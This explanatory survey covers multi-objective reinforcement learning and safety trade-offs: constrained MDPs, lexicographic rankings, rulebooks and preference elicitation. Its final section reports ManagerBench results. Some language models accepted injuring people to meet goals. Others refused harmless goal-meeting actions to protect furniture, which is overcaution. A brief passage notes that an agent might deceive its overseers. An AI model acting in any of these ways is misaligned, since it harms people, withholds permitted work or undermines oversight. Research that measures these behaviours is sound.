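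A limit of one collision per 1,000 hours picks the medium policy, because it makes the most deliveries within the limit. A strict ranking that puts safety first picks the slow policy, giving up nine deliveries an hour to avoid one collision in 10,000 hours.

A weighted sum can produce each of these policies with the right weight, so here the methods differ mainly in what the engineer has to know. Setting a limit requires knowing what collision rate is acceptable, while using a weighted sum requires knowing how large the penalty for a collision should be, and researchers have often set that penalty far too low.

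### The crash rates that driving rewards accepted

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents by reinforcement learning. For nine of the papers, the team could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher total.

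The researchers also calculated how much risk each reward function would accept. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a trip. The corresponding distance between crashes is

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

where the 0.5 accounts for the half trip before the crash. For example, suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100, a crash earns −900 and staying parked earns 0. Then p is 0.9, and the reward function favours driving even if the car crashes every 95 kilometres. To demand 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the engineer would have to raise the crash penalty to about a million.

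Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. That estimate is rough, and one of the reward functions came from a racing game, but neither problem comes close to explaining the difference.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A small crash penalty has a practical advantage. If the penalty is large and the agent still drives badly, it correctly learns not to drive at all and then stops improving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the agent gets better. Their study covers research from 2021 and earlier, so it doesn't show how today's self-driving cars weigh collisions.

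If the delivery robot can also stay in its depot, with no deliveries and no collisions, staying there has a higher weighted sum than all three policies once the penalty for a collision exceeds the reward for 24,000 deliveries. With this option available, the slow policy never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the collision penalty. Staying in the depot is also the best option under a strict ranking with safety first.

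### Limits and Lagrange multipliers

A constrained Markov decision process adds k limits to the usual problem:

maximise V(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, k

V(π) is the expected total of the main reward, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, such as collisions, and bᵢ is the limit on that cost. The usual training method gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, which acts as a price for going over the limit:

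L(π, λ) = V(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ(Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ)

The agent learns to maximise L while the program adjusts the multipliers:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ))

The step size η controls how fast the multipliers change. A multiplier rises while its cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. For any fixed multipliers, L is a weighted sum apart from a constant, so standard algorithms can maximise it. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, the program finds the weights.

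The engineer sets a limit of one collision per 1,000 hours and doesn't have to decide how many deliveries a collision is worth. The multiplier starts at zero, and the robot learns the fast policy, which exceeds the limit by four collisions per 1,000 hours. The multiplier then rises until it passes 1,500 deliveries per collision. At that point the robot switches to the medium policy, which exactly meets the limit, and the multiplier stops changing.

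A limit of two collisions is more awkward because no policy has exactly two. The multiplier can swing around 1,500 while the robot switches between the fast and medium policies. In theory, it is best to use the fast policy a quarter of the time and the medium one otherwise, which averages two collisions and 25.5 deliveries an hour. But if a company does this by running a quarter of its robots on the fast policy, people near those robots face five collisions per 1,000 hours.

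The average can also hide bad episodes. A robot that has no collisions for 9,999 hours and ten in the next hour still meets a limit of one per 1,000 hours. Preventing this requires a different kind of limit, such as one on the probability of a collision in each episode or on the average of the worst 1% of episodes.

### Ten limits at once

Limits that are reasonable separately may be impossible to meet together. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies and ten limits, each of which independently rules out half of the policies. On average, about one policy meets all ten limits. With sixteen limits, the chance that any policy meets them all is only about 1.5%. Real limits are not independent, so the true figures could be much higher or lower. For example, among policies that meet a limit on collisions, a limit on near misses removes few, but a minimum number of deliveries may remove nearly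 all.

If no policy meets every limit, at least one multiplier keeps growing. The main reward gradually stops affecting the agent's behaviour, and the agent trades one limit off against another. Which limit it breaks can depend on the units. Measuring delays in seconds instead of minutes makes the overrun 60 times larger, so its multiplier grows 60 times as fast. That multiplier also applies to a cost that is 60 times larger, so delays initially gain influence 3,600 times as fast, although they are no more important than before.

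Multipliers also affect each other. When the multiplier on collisions rises, the robot slows down and exceeds its limit on late deliveries. The multiplier on lateness then rises, and the robot speeds up again. With ten limits, any two could interact this way.

Overlapping limits make the multipliers hard to interpret. Suppose the robot always has ten near misses for every collision, and the engineer limits collisions to one and near misses to ten, which amounts to the same limit. The medium policy is best whenever λ₁ + 10λ₂ is between 1,500 and 90,000, so λ₁, the multiplier for collisions, could be zero even though collisions matter a great deal.

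The chance of breaking at least one limit in a single episode also grows with the number of limits. If the robot breaks each of ten limits in 1% of episodes, and violations are independent, it breaks at least one in nearly 10% of episodes. To keep that figure at or below 1% whether or not violations are independent, the engineer could allow the robot to break each limit in at most 0.1% of episodes.

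C-MORL came close to handling ten limits at once. In the nine-objective building task, it improved one objective while keeping the other eight above minimum values. But those minimums change with each new policy, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can reliably obey eight fixed safety limits.

### Rankings with thresholds

A lexicographic ordering compares policies on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. Ranking safety first reverses GCR-PPO's rule of putting the task first. With continuous returns, however, exact ties almost never happen, so the last nine of ten objectives would have practically no influence.

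*Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example in which one option violates two ranked rules by 1 and 1,000,000, and another violates them by 1.001 and 1. A strict ranking picks the first option because it is 0.1% better on the top rule.

Thresholds give the lower ranks more influence. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, defines the excess on rule i as

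eᵢ(π) = max(qᵢ(π) − γᵢ, 0)

Here qᵢ(π) is the policy's risk of violating the rule and γᵢ is the acceptable level. Starting with the set of all policies, Π₀, each rank keeps only those with the smallest excess:

Πᵢ = { π in Πᵢ₋₁ : eᵢ(π) is as small as possible }

With a threshold of one collision, the medium and slow policies both have zero excess, so the medium policy ranks first because it makes more deliveries. With a threshold of 0.5, all three policies exceed the limit, so a constrained problem would have no solution, but the slow policy still ranks first because its excess is smallest.

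Small changes in a threshold can greatly reduce performance on other objectives. Tightening the threshold by 5%, to 0.95 collisions, leaves only the slow policy with zero excess and reduces deliveries by nine an hour. A limit on average collisions would allow the robot to split its time equally between the medium and slow policies and make 19.5 deliveries an hour.

If the third of ten thresholds can't be met, the ranking favors the policy that exceeds it by the least. That usually leaves a single policy, so the seven lower-ranked rules don't affect the choice. A lower rule matters only when several policies meet all the thresholds above it.

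In thresholded lexicographic learning, an agent applies the same idea to individual actions. It estimates the future return Qᵢ(s, a) on each objective, caps it at a threshold tᵢ, and compares actions by

min(Qᵢ(s, a), tᵢ)

An agent that ranks its objectives compares actions on the top objective first and moves down the list only when actions tie. Because Qᵢ, its estimate for objective i, covers only future rewards, the agent can exceed a limit set for a whole trip. For example, a robot allowed a 1% risk of collision per trip may accept another 1% after already taking 0.8% on a busy street. It could avoid this by tracking the risk it has already taken, but with ten limits it would have to learn from ten running totals.

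### Rankings written as weights

Wongpiromsarn argues in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that "if safety truly comes first, you can't capture that with a single weight". A single weight is enough for the three robot policies, because any weight above 90,000 deliveries per collision gives the same choice as the strict ranking. But suppose the robot learns a fourth policy, with ten deliveries an hour and 0.8999 collisions. The strict ranking puts this policy first, while a weighted sum does so only if the weight is above 50 million deliveries per collision. An engineer who doesn't know all the policies in advance can't be sure that a given weight is large enough.

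*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) approximates a ranking with a weighted sum controlled by a parameter k. As k grows, the weights of lower-ranked rules become negligible compared with those of higher-ranked rules. For any two decisions, a large enough k gives the same preference as the ranking.

With ten ranks, the lowest weights can become too small to register in ordinary computer arithmetic. If each rule has 1/100 of the weight of the one above it, the tenth has a weight of 10⁻¹⁸ relative to the first. Neural networks often use numbers with about seven significant digits. If the violations are of similar size, rounding would erase the fifth rule, whose relative weight is 10⁻⁸, and those below it from the total. The lower rules can still have an effect when the higher violations are exactly zero.

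### Low-impact agents and soft maximin

In 2021, Vamplew and colleagues tested safety as a separate objective in low-impact agents. One objective rewards such an agent for its task, and another penalises it for changing its surroundings in ways the task doesn't require. This penalty avoids the need for a separate objective for every possible hazard, but it can also apply to harmless changes. Some of the agents had to reach a satisfactory safety score before performance counted. The tests used small artificial problems, such as *BreakableBottles*, in which an agent has to deliver bottles without breaking them.

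Soft maximin replaces the threshold with a smooth score that makes large losses very expensive. A function with this shape is

f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Here x is the gain or loss on one objective compared with a neutral level. The agent maximises the sum of f(x) over all objectives. A gain of 5 adds 1.8 to the score, while a loss of 5 subtracts 147.

For the delivery robot, suppose the neutral levels are 20 deliveries an hour and one collision per 1,000 hours. If five deliveries or one collision counts as one unit, the results are:

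| Policy | Deliveries compared with neutral | Safety compared with neutral | Plain sum | Soft maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | +2 | −4 | −2 | −52.5 |
| Medium | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.59 |
| Slow | −1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.6 |

Like Lorenz dominance, this score requires a common scale. If the engineer counts collisions per 100,000 hours instead, the slow policy's gain on safety becomes 10 units, its score rises to 0.68, and it beats the medium policy.

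The protection also weakens as the engineer adds objectives. With two objectives, a gain of 1 on speed makes up for a loss of about 0.53 on safety. With ten, gains of 1 on each of the other nine make up for a safety loss of nearly 2. This is still much stricter than an equally weighted sum, which would accept a loss of 9. A fixed limit on safety, however, doesn't loosen with more objectives.

Chebyshev scalarisation avoids this problem because it counts only the largest weighted shortfall. But Shah and Jeewa point out that it may not find a Pareto-optimal policy. If safety has the largest weighted shortfall, improving the other nine objectives doesn't change the score, so an agent has no reason to improve them.

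The score also depends on whether the function is applied to the total or to each reward. If a robot loses 5 at one step and gains 5 at the next, applying the function to the total gives a score of zero, while applying it to each step gives about −146. The soft maximin paper describes the second approach as more cautious but slower to learn. In tests on *BreakableBottles*, soft maximin learned the task faster than a thresholded agent and was safer in some circumstances. These tests had only two objectives, so they couldn't show whether the protection weakens at ten.

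Engineers could also combine the methods by putting all the safety objectives in one group and the performance objectives in another, using a soft score within each group, and ranking the safety group first. Ten objectives would then need only two ranks. A bad result on one safety objective would still greatly lower the safety group's score, but enough small gains on other safety objectives could outweigh a small loss.

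### Rulebooks

A rulebook ranks rules but need not order every pair. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli developed it further in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks* (2026).

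Each rule r measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may be worse on a rule only if it is better on a more important one. This definition cannot lead to circular preferences. If no rule has priority over another, it reduces to Pareto dominance, and if all the rules are strictly ordered, it gives a lexicographic ranking.

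Rulebooks also cover cases where a car cannot meet every hard limit. The Iowa State University article describes a pedestrian stepping out so suddenly that the car must risk hitting either the pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle. A method that requires zero collisions has no solution, but the car must still act, and a rulebook lets it compare the two violations. Lawmakers could also fix a few priorities, such as avoiding harm before staying in lane, and let manufacturers rank the remaining rules.

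Even a partial ranking makes many more outcomes comparable. Suppose ten rules have random, independent violations and two of them have priority over the other eight. In half of all random pairs, one outcome is better on both top rules and therefore better overall. Without priorities, one outcome dominates the other in only one pair out of 512. But the eight lower rules affect the comparison only when the outcomes tie on a top rule, so their influence also depends on thresholds.

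*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) shows how much depends on the way each rule measures risk. In its example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding pedestrians comes first, then keeping to the lane, then traffic flow and passenger comfort, with neither of the last two ranked above the other. Slowing down may encourage someone to cross, because pedestrians may think the car is giving way.

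The table gives each action's collision risk, using the square of the impact speed as the violation.

| Action | Chance of collision | Average violation | Average of worst 1% of cases | Average of worst 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over one metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional value at risk is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, and that fraction can change which action looks safer. Keeping speed looks safer than slowing gently on average and in the worst 1% of cases, but slowing gently looks safer in the worst 0.1%.

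Any of the four actions can be the best one under the same ranking. If the rulebook allows a 0.1% chance of collision, the car should keep its speed, because this breaks none of the other rules. If it allows no chance of collision, the car should move over when the lane rule permits a deviation of one metre and brake hard when it doesn't. The car should slow gently if the rulebook allows a worst-case violation of 200 but no deviation from the lane. With ten rules, someone would have to choose ten risk measures and ten thresholds as well as the ranking.

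A ranking also protects only what it lists. The example was inspired by an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road. The top rule in the example covers only pedestrians, so moving over counts as having no collision risk.

### How many rules researchers have tried

Wongpiromsarn's later paper tests a car merging onto a highway with seven rules in four ranks. From the top down, the ranks are:

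- avoiding collisions with the car in front and the car behind
- not forcing the car behind to brake
- keeping a three-second gap to both cars
- comfortable acceleration and comfortable steering

The program then combines rules of equal rank, which leaves four. For collisions and for gaps, it uses the worse of the two violations. For comfort, it uses a weighted sum, so someone still has to choose a weight.

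The program searches for the best policy by dividing the possible policies into boxes and discarding any boxes that cannot contain it. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best on each rule. Calculating this bound requires knowing in advance how fast each risk can change as the policy changes. Wongpiromsarn also checked the method on a problem with a known solution, but that problem has only one rule, so it doesn't test priorities.

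Eight numbers describe the merging car's path, and halving each one's range once creates 2⁸ = 256 boxes. This method would be impractical for training a neural network, which has thousands of parameters or more. Earlier rulebook algorithms can handle longer tasks efficiently, but according to Wongpiromsarn, they require risk to be measured as an average and violations to be added up over time, so they can't measure risk by the worst 1% of cases.

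Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues instead search for paths through a graph. The set of best paths under a rulebook can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so their algorithm finds a smaller set that approximates it within a chosen tolerance. The algorithm was more than 100 times faster than existing methods.

The tolerance doesn't fully solve the problem of tiny differences in the top-ranked objective. In the earlier example, a 10% tolerance makes violations of (1, 1,000,000) and (1.001, 1) equivalent, so the algorithm may keep only the first. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues considered a definition that would prefer the second, but under it, option A can be an acceptable substitute for B, and B at least as good as C, without A being an acceptable substitute for C. Their search can discard paths safely only if such chains of comparisons hold.

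## Where the trade-off comes from: learning people's preferences over many objectives

Someone has to supply the limits, rankings and weights that the earlier methods need. A delivery robot can learn from experience that its fast policy makes 1,500 more deliveries than its medium one for each extra collision, but it can't learn from that experience whether the extra deliveries are worth the collision.

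### Two owners, one robot

Suppose two companies run identical robots in identical buildings. One would give up 1,000 deliveries to prevent a collision, and the other would give up 10,000. Both robots meet the same situations and receive the same rewards, because the reward vector only counts deliveries and collisions. A learning algorithm given the same data produces the same policy, or the same random mix of policies. But the fast policy is best for one company and the medium policy for the other, so at least one of them gets the wrong policy.

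The argument assumes that the robots' data contain no information about their owners' preferences. If each robot could read its company's safety manual or see its owner wince after a near miss, the two robots would have different data and could learn different policies. But that extra information would come from people, not from the ten rewards.

### Defaults, behaviour and models of human values

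An engineer could give every objective the same weight to avoid asking anyone for their preferences, but the choice of policy would then depend on the units. Suppose the delivery robot's score is its deliveries per hour minus its collisions. With collisions counted per 1,000 hours, the fast policy scores highest, with 30 − 5 = 25. Counted per 10,000 hours, the medium policy does, with 24 − 10 = 14. Counted per 100,000 hours, the slow policy does, with 15 − 90 = −75, just ahead of the medium one's −76. Whoever chooses the units therefore sets the trade-off, perhaps without noticing. A fairness rule is also a human choice, and Lorenz dominance depends on the units too.

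The agent could instead infer preferences from what people do. If a manager always runs the medium policy, the most deliveries she would give up to avoid one collision is somewhere between 1,500 and 90,000, a sixtyfold range. Even that range holds only if she knew about the other two policies and chose carefully. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) adds that a reward inferred from behaviour may be inadequate unless the person's preferences satisfy certain axioms.

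A general model of human values is also trained on many people's judgments, and its designers have to decide how to combine judgments that conflict. Many such models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability that someone prefers one to the other. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier findings that this method can violate a preference that all the annotators share. When annotators judge by different criteria, the method in effect ranks the options by Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival it beats in each person's ranking.

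Suppose six of ten annotators rank the robot's policies fast, medium, slow, and the other four rank them medium, slow, fast. If a policy gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, medium wins with 14 points to 12 for fast and 4 for slow. Removing the slow policy, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner, because fast then beats medium by 6 to 4. Some researchers avoid this problem by treating each group of annotators as a separate objective, but someone still has to choose among the resulting policies.

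### The dispute over a single reward

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs a separate reward for each objective. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might have to learn to navigate, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences, and can come from human feedback. They treat multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise.

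Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, since a number is a vector of length one. Turning a vector into a number also loses information. In their example, when fuel prices jump, an engineer has to retrain a self-driving car that learned from one combined reward, while a multi-policy agent only has to change a weight. They also argue that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict ranking of objectives.

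Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a single reward attached to states and actions can order all policies the same way as a rule for combining several returns only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Rules that rank the objectives, set limits on them or take the minimum return all fail, except in trivial cases.

The reason is that any expected total reward is linear in how often the agent does each thing:

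V(π) = Σ R(s, a) × d(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

Here d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. If the rule depends only on ten returns, two policies with the same ten returns tie, so the single reward must give them the same total. A linear function that stays fixed whenever ten other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of those ten, plus a constant.

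Yet anyone who already knows which deterministic policy they want can write a single reward for it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* assigns +1 to every action the policy would take and −1 to any other. One reward is enough here, but its writer has already made the trade-off. Skalse and Abate consider the full ordering of policies more important, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy and need a reward that ranks the imperfect ones correctly.

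*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives exact conditions under which a single reward can represent someone's preferences. Abel and Ho restate these conditions in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) as the four classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern plus a fifth about how preferences behave over time. One of the classic axioms requires the person to be able to compare any two options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this rules out goals that people regard as incomparable, as some regard money and human life. Abel and Ho also argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

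The two sides partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues focus on abilities and suggest that many different rewards could produce similar ones. If they are right, an agent's intelligence is no evidence that it has the right goals. In the 2021 preprint of their reply, Vamplew and colleagues write that an artificial agent's ethics and goals can only come from humans, who disagree with each other. An agent with ten objectives needs that human input whether it receives ten rewards or one, but keeping the rewards separate makes the trade-off easier to inspect and change.

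### Asking people to compare

Since people find it easier to compare actual outcomes than to state weights, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, built a method around such comparisons. It assumes that a person has a utility for each outcome but perceives it with some random error of size σ. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

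Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 × σ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the utilities are equal. If the utilities are 0.6 and 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the person picks A 76% of the time. If σ is 0.01, the person almost always picks A.

The program represents the unknown utility function with a Gaussian process, which gives every return vector an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. Because the process assumes that similar vectors have similar utilities, an answer about two policies also shifts the estimates for policies with similar returns. To choose the next question, the program calculates each policy's expected improvement over the best one so far. This favours policies with high or uncertain estimates.

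In the pairwise version, the user compares the current favourite with one new policy at a time. In the ranking version, the user keeps an ordered list and inserts each new policy into it. Zintgraf and colleagues tested both on simulated users with five objectives, and ranking led to better policies with the same number of items. They then gave 50 online participants a minute with each method to choose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days working from home. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions. The two methods led to similar results, but most participants preferred ranking.

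### Eleven objectives in Amsterdam

The same researchers also worked with Amsterdam's traffic department on one of the city's busiest areas. They simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic under 256 signal settings, ten times each. The eleven objectives measured delays and queue lengths for different directions and types of traveller. After removing dominated settings, they had 75 left. If the eleven objectives had been independent, at least 224 settings would have remained on average. Many of the objectives must therefore overlap.

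Two experts from the department then used the program to look for their preferred setting, and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time on pairwise questions | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time on ranking questions | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking and found the program useful. The study has no accuracy figure because the experts' true utilities were unknown, so nobody could check whether they had found their best setting. In the pairwise version, each expert saw fewer than a third of the 75 settings.

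The two experts chose the same setting with ranking but different ones with pairwise questions, so at least one of them chose differently depending on how the program asked. Two people provide only limited evidence, but the result suggests that the form of the questions can influence the trade-off the program finds.

### What ten objectives cost in questions

A yes/no answer can at best halve the number of possible weightings. With ten objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 weightings. Sixteen answers can distinguish only 65,536, so identifying one weighting takes at least 17 answers. The minimum is 4 for two objectives and 22 for sixteen. At roughly ten seconds per question, the Amsterdam experts' pace in the pairwise version, 17 answers would take about three minutes.

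Seventeen answers is surprisingly few, but it is enough only if the questions are ideal and every answer is right. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 are right is about 17%. Each answer then provides about 0.53 bits of information, so even ideal questions would take about 31 answers.

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) narrows down the possible utility functions with each answer. It assumes the answers contain no errors, though it cites related methods that tolerate some. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) treats errors as more likely when the two options are close in value. If so, the answers to the last questions are the least reliable, because those questions compare options that the person values almost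 equally, but mistakes between such options also do the least harm.

Choosing better questions can reduce how many the user has to answer. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) use several models of the user's preferences to choose each pair of options for the user to compare. On computer configuration and route planning, their method needed fewer questions than earlier methods.

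*QUIVER* (2026) combines comparisons with a more informative type of question, in which the user adjusts one objective until two outcomes seem equally good. Suppose the manager says that the fast policy would be as good as the medium one if it had two collisions per 1,000 hours instead of five. It would then make 6,000 more deliveries than the medium policy and have one more collision, so she values avoiding a collision as much as making 6,000 deliveries. A choice between the two policies would show only whether she values it at more or less than 1,500 deliveries. However, the adjustment question takes more mental effort, and the answer can still be wrong.

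An agent can also ask questions while it searches. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) does this and never computes the whole Pareto front. That could matter a great deal with ten objectives, where the original version of the algorithm may need billions of searches. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) allows for several sets of weights, either because different people use the system or because one person's priorities depend on the context. The program then has to learn each set and how common it is.

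All these costs rise steeply if the utility is not a weighted sum. A Choquet integral gives a weight μ to every group of objectives, so a group can count for more or less than its members do separately. With the returns sorted from lowest to highest, as s₁ to s_d, and s₀ = 0, it is

C(v) = Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) × μ(the objectives ranked i-th or higher)

Suppose two objectives have weights of 0.3 and 0.2 separately and 1 together. A policy worth (10, 0) scores 3, one worth (0, 10) scores 2, and a balanced one worth (4, 4) scores 4. The balanced policy therefore ranks first under this utility, which it would not do under any weighted sum.

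*Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (2020) gives the number of free parameters in a Choquet capacity as 2ⁿ − 2 for n objectives, compared with n − 1 for ordinary weights. With ten objectives, that is 1,022 instead of 9. According to *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008), asking people directly about the capacity's values would take roughly 4ⁿ questions. For ten objectives that is about a million questions, or four months of non-stop answers at ten seconds each. If only pairs of objectives can interact, the number of parameters falls to 55, but the engineer has ruled out some preferences before asking anyone.

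### Sixty options and one overseer

When an agent trained on ten objectives offers about sixty undominated policies, as in the Xi'an transport study, its overseer has to compare policies across a table of 600 numbers. In principle, six yes/no answers could single out one of the sixty. But if answers about some policies give no information about the others, finding the favourite takes 59 comparisons, because every other policy has to lose at least once. The program asking the questions can reduce that number only by making assumptions about the person's utility, which then fill in whatever the answers leave open. Zintgraf and colleagues' program, for example, starts by assuming equal weights and drops that assumption after a few questions.

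Most evidence on how well people make such comparisons involves fewer objectives. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), participants compared ten real phone contracts on six criteria, such as monthly fee and data allowance. The paper describes six criteria as feasible for people to judge accurately and notes that effort generally depends on the number of criteria. The Amsterdam experts managed eleven, but they were professionals comparing delays and queues, which are much more alike than safety, cost and comfort.

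Someone comparing two policies on ten objectives might well take a shortcut, such as counting the objectives on which each is better. Their preferences can then form a cycle. For example, if three policies have returns of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), the second beats the first on two of the three objectives, the third beats the second on two, and the first beats the third on two. No utility function fits these preferences. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns several reward functions from comparisons, assumes that such cycles don't occur and leaves them to future work.

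A shorter list is easier to judge, but choosing what goes on it is part of the decision. If the program shows 12 policies out of 60, the overseer never considers the other 48, and the safest policy may be among them. Applying a fixed safety limit before making the shortlist would at least remove the unacceptable policies. Showing the best policy on each objective would also help the overseer see what the compromise gives up.

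Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent should recognise when it is too unsure about the desired trade-off, and then ask a responsible person or shut down safely. The robot doesn't need to ask the manager who always runs the medium policy, because that policy is best for every trade-off consistent with her choices. If it then learns a policy with 20 deliveries an hour and 0.95 collisions per 1,000 hours, it should ask, because the new policy is better if she would give up more than 80,000 deliveries to avoid one collision, and her choices don't rule that out.

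Sometimes a system has no time to ask people what they prefer. In Vamplew and colleagues' example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory and flies into the production line, and the system has to act at once and report its decision afterwards. They propose a cycle in which the agent learns a set of policies, selects one and acts, and an overseer then reviews the outcome and adjusts the utility function or adds an objective. They concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

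## Tests of agents that must weigh safety against efficiency on their own

Several research teams have tested what agents do when a task conflicts with safety and nobody is there to decide. The agents are language models given a task, a performance target and a few rules. The researchers didn't train them with weight-conditioned networks or any other explicit many-objective method, so the results are only indirect evidence about those methods. The results show whether capable models keep to priorities that most people would expect. People have to decide what the correct trade-off is, so each team had to choose its own standard of good behaviour.

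### People, goals and furniture

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,440 management problems written with the help of language models. Each problem gives the tested model an operational goal, a measure of success and two options. In 1,428 problems, the option that meets the goal harms people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers, while the other is safe but performs worse. In the remaining 1,012, the option that meets the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

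In this test, a model should put people's safety above its goal, and its goal above furniture. A model that always avoids damage scores perfectly on the problems where people could be harmed but fails the ones where only furniture is at risk, so the test penalizes both too little caution and too much. The problems also pressure the model by describing the harm as small, hard to trace, and already accepted by competitors.

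The table shows how often each model made the intended choice. The last column gives results from a repeat of the test on people, with an added instruction that the model must achieve its goal and that "nothing else matters".

| Model | Avoided harming people | Accepted damage to objects | Combined score | Avoided harming people when told only the goal matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% | 12.8 | 1.1% |
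| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 97.4% | 33.9 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 60.7 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 67.4 | 0.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% | 58.6 | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 22.7 | 89.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 rarely harmed people, but in 87% of the control problems it gave up its goal in order to protect furniture. The Qwen models made the opposite mistake by nearly always putting the goal first.

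The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it gives the same weight to needlessly sacrificing efficiency to protect furniture as to needlessly injuring a person. GPT-4o scores slightly higher than GPT-5, although it chose to harm people in 56% of problems and GPT-5 did so in only 13%. Anyone who considers injuries much worse would rank GPT-5 higher.

A model could avoid both kinds of error by following a simple rule, "meet the goal unless people get hurt", which would score 100% on both sets of problems. When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful, the models' ratings were broadly similar to those of human volunteers. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to the models' priorities rather than to a poor understanding of harm.

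Some models behaved more as if they were maximizing a weighted sum of their objectives than following a ranking of them. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models were more willing to harm people when the operational benefit was 50% than when it was 10%. The size of the benefit made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the models became more careful when the harmful option affected 15% of people instead of 5%.

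With the extra instruction, Gemini's rate of avoiding harm fell from 56% to less than 1%, while the rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 11 and 6 percentage points. A single careless sentence from a user can therefore remove most of the protection, although Gemini was arguably only obeying, since the instruction sets the priority explicitly.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The format is also artificial, since a model can't propose a third option or ask anyone, and the researchers counted a refusal to choose as an error.

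### When the agent has to find the harmful option itself

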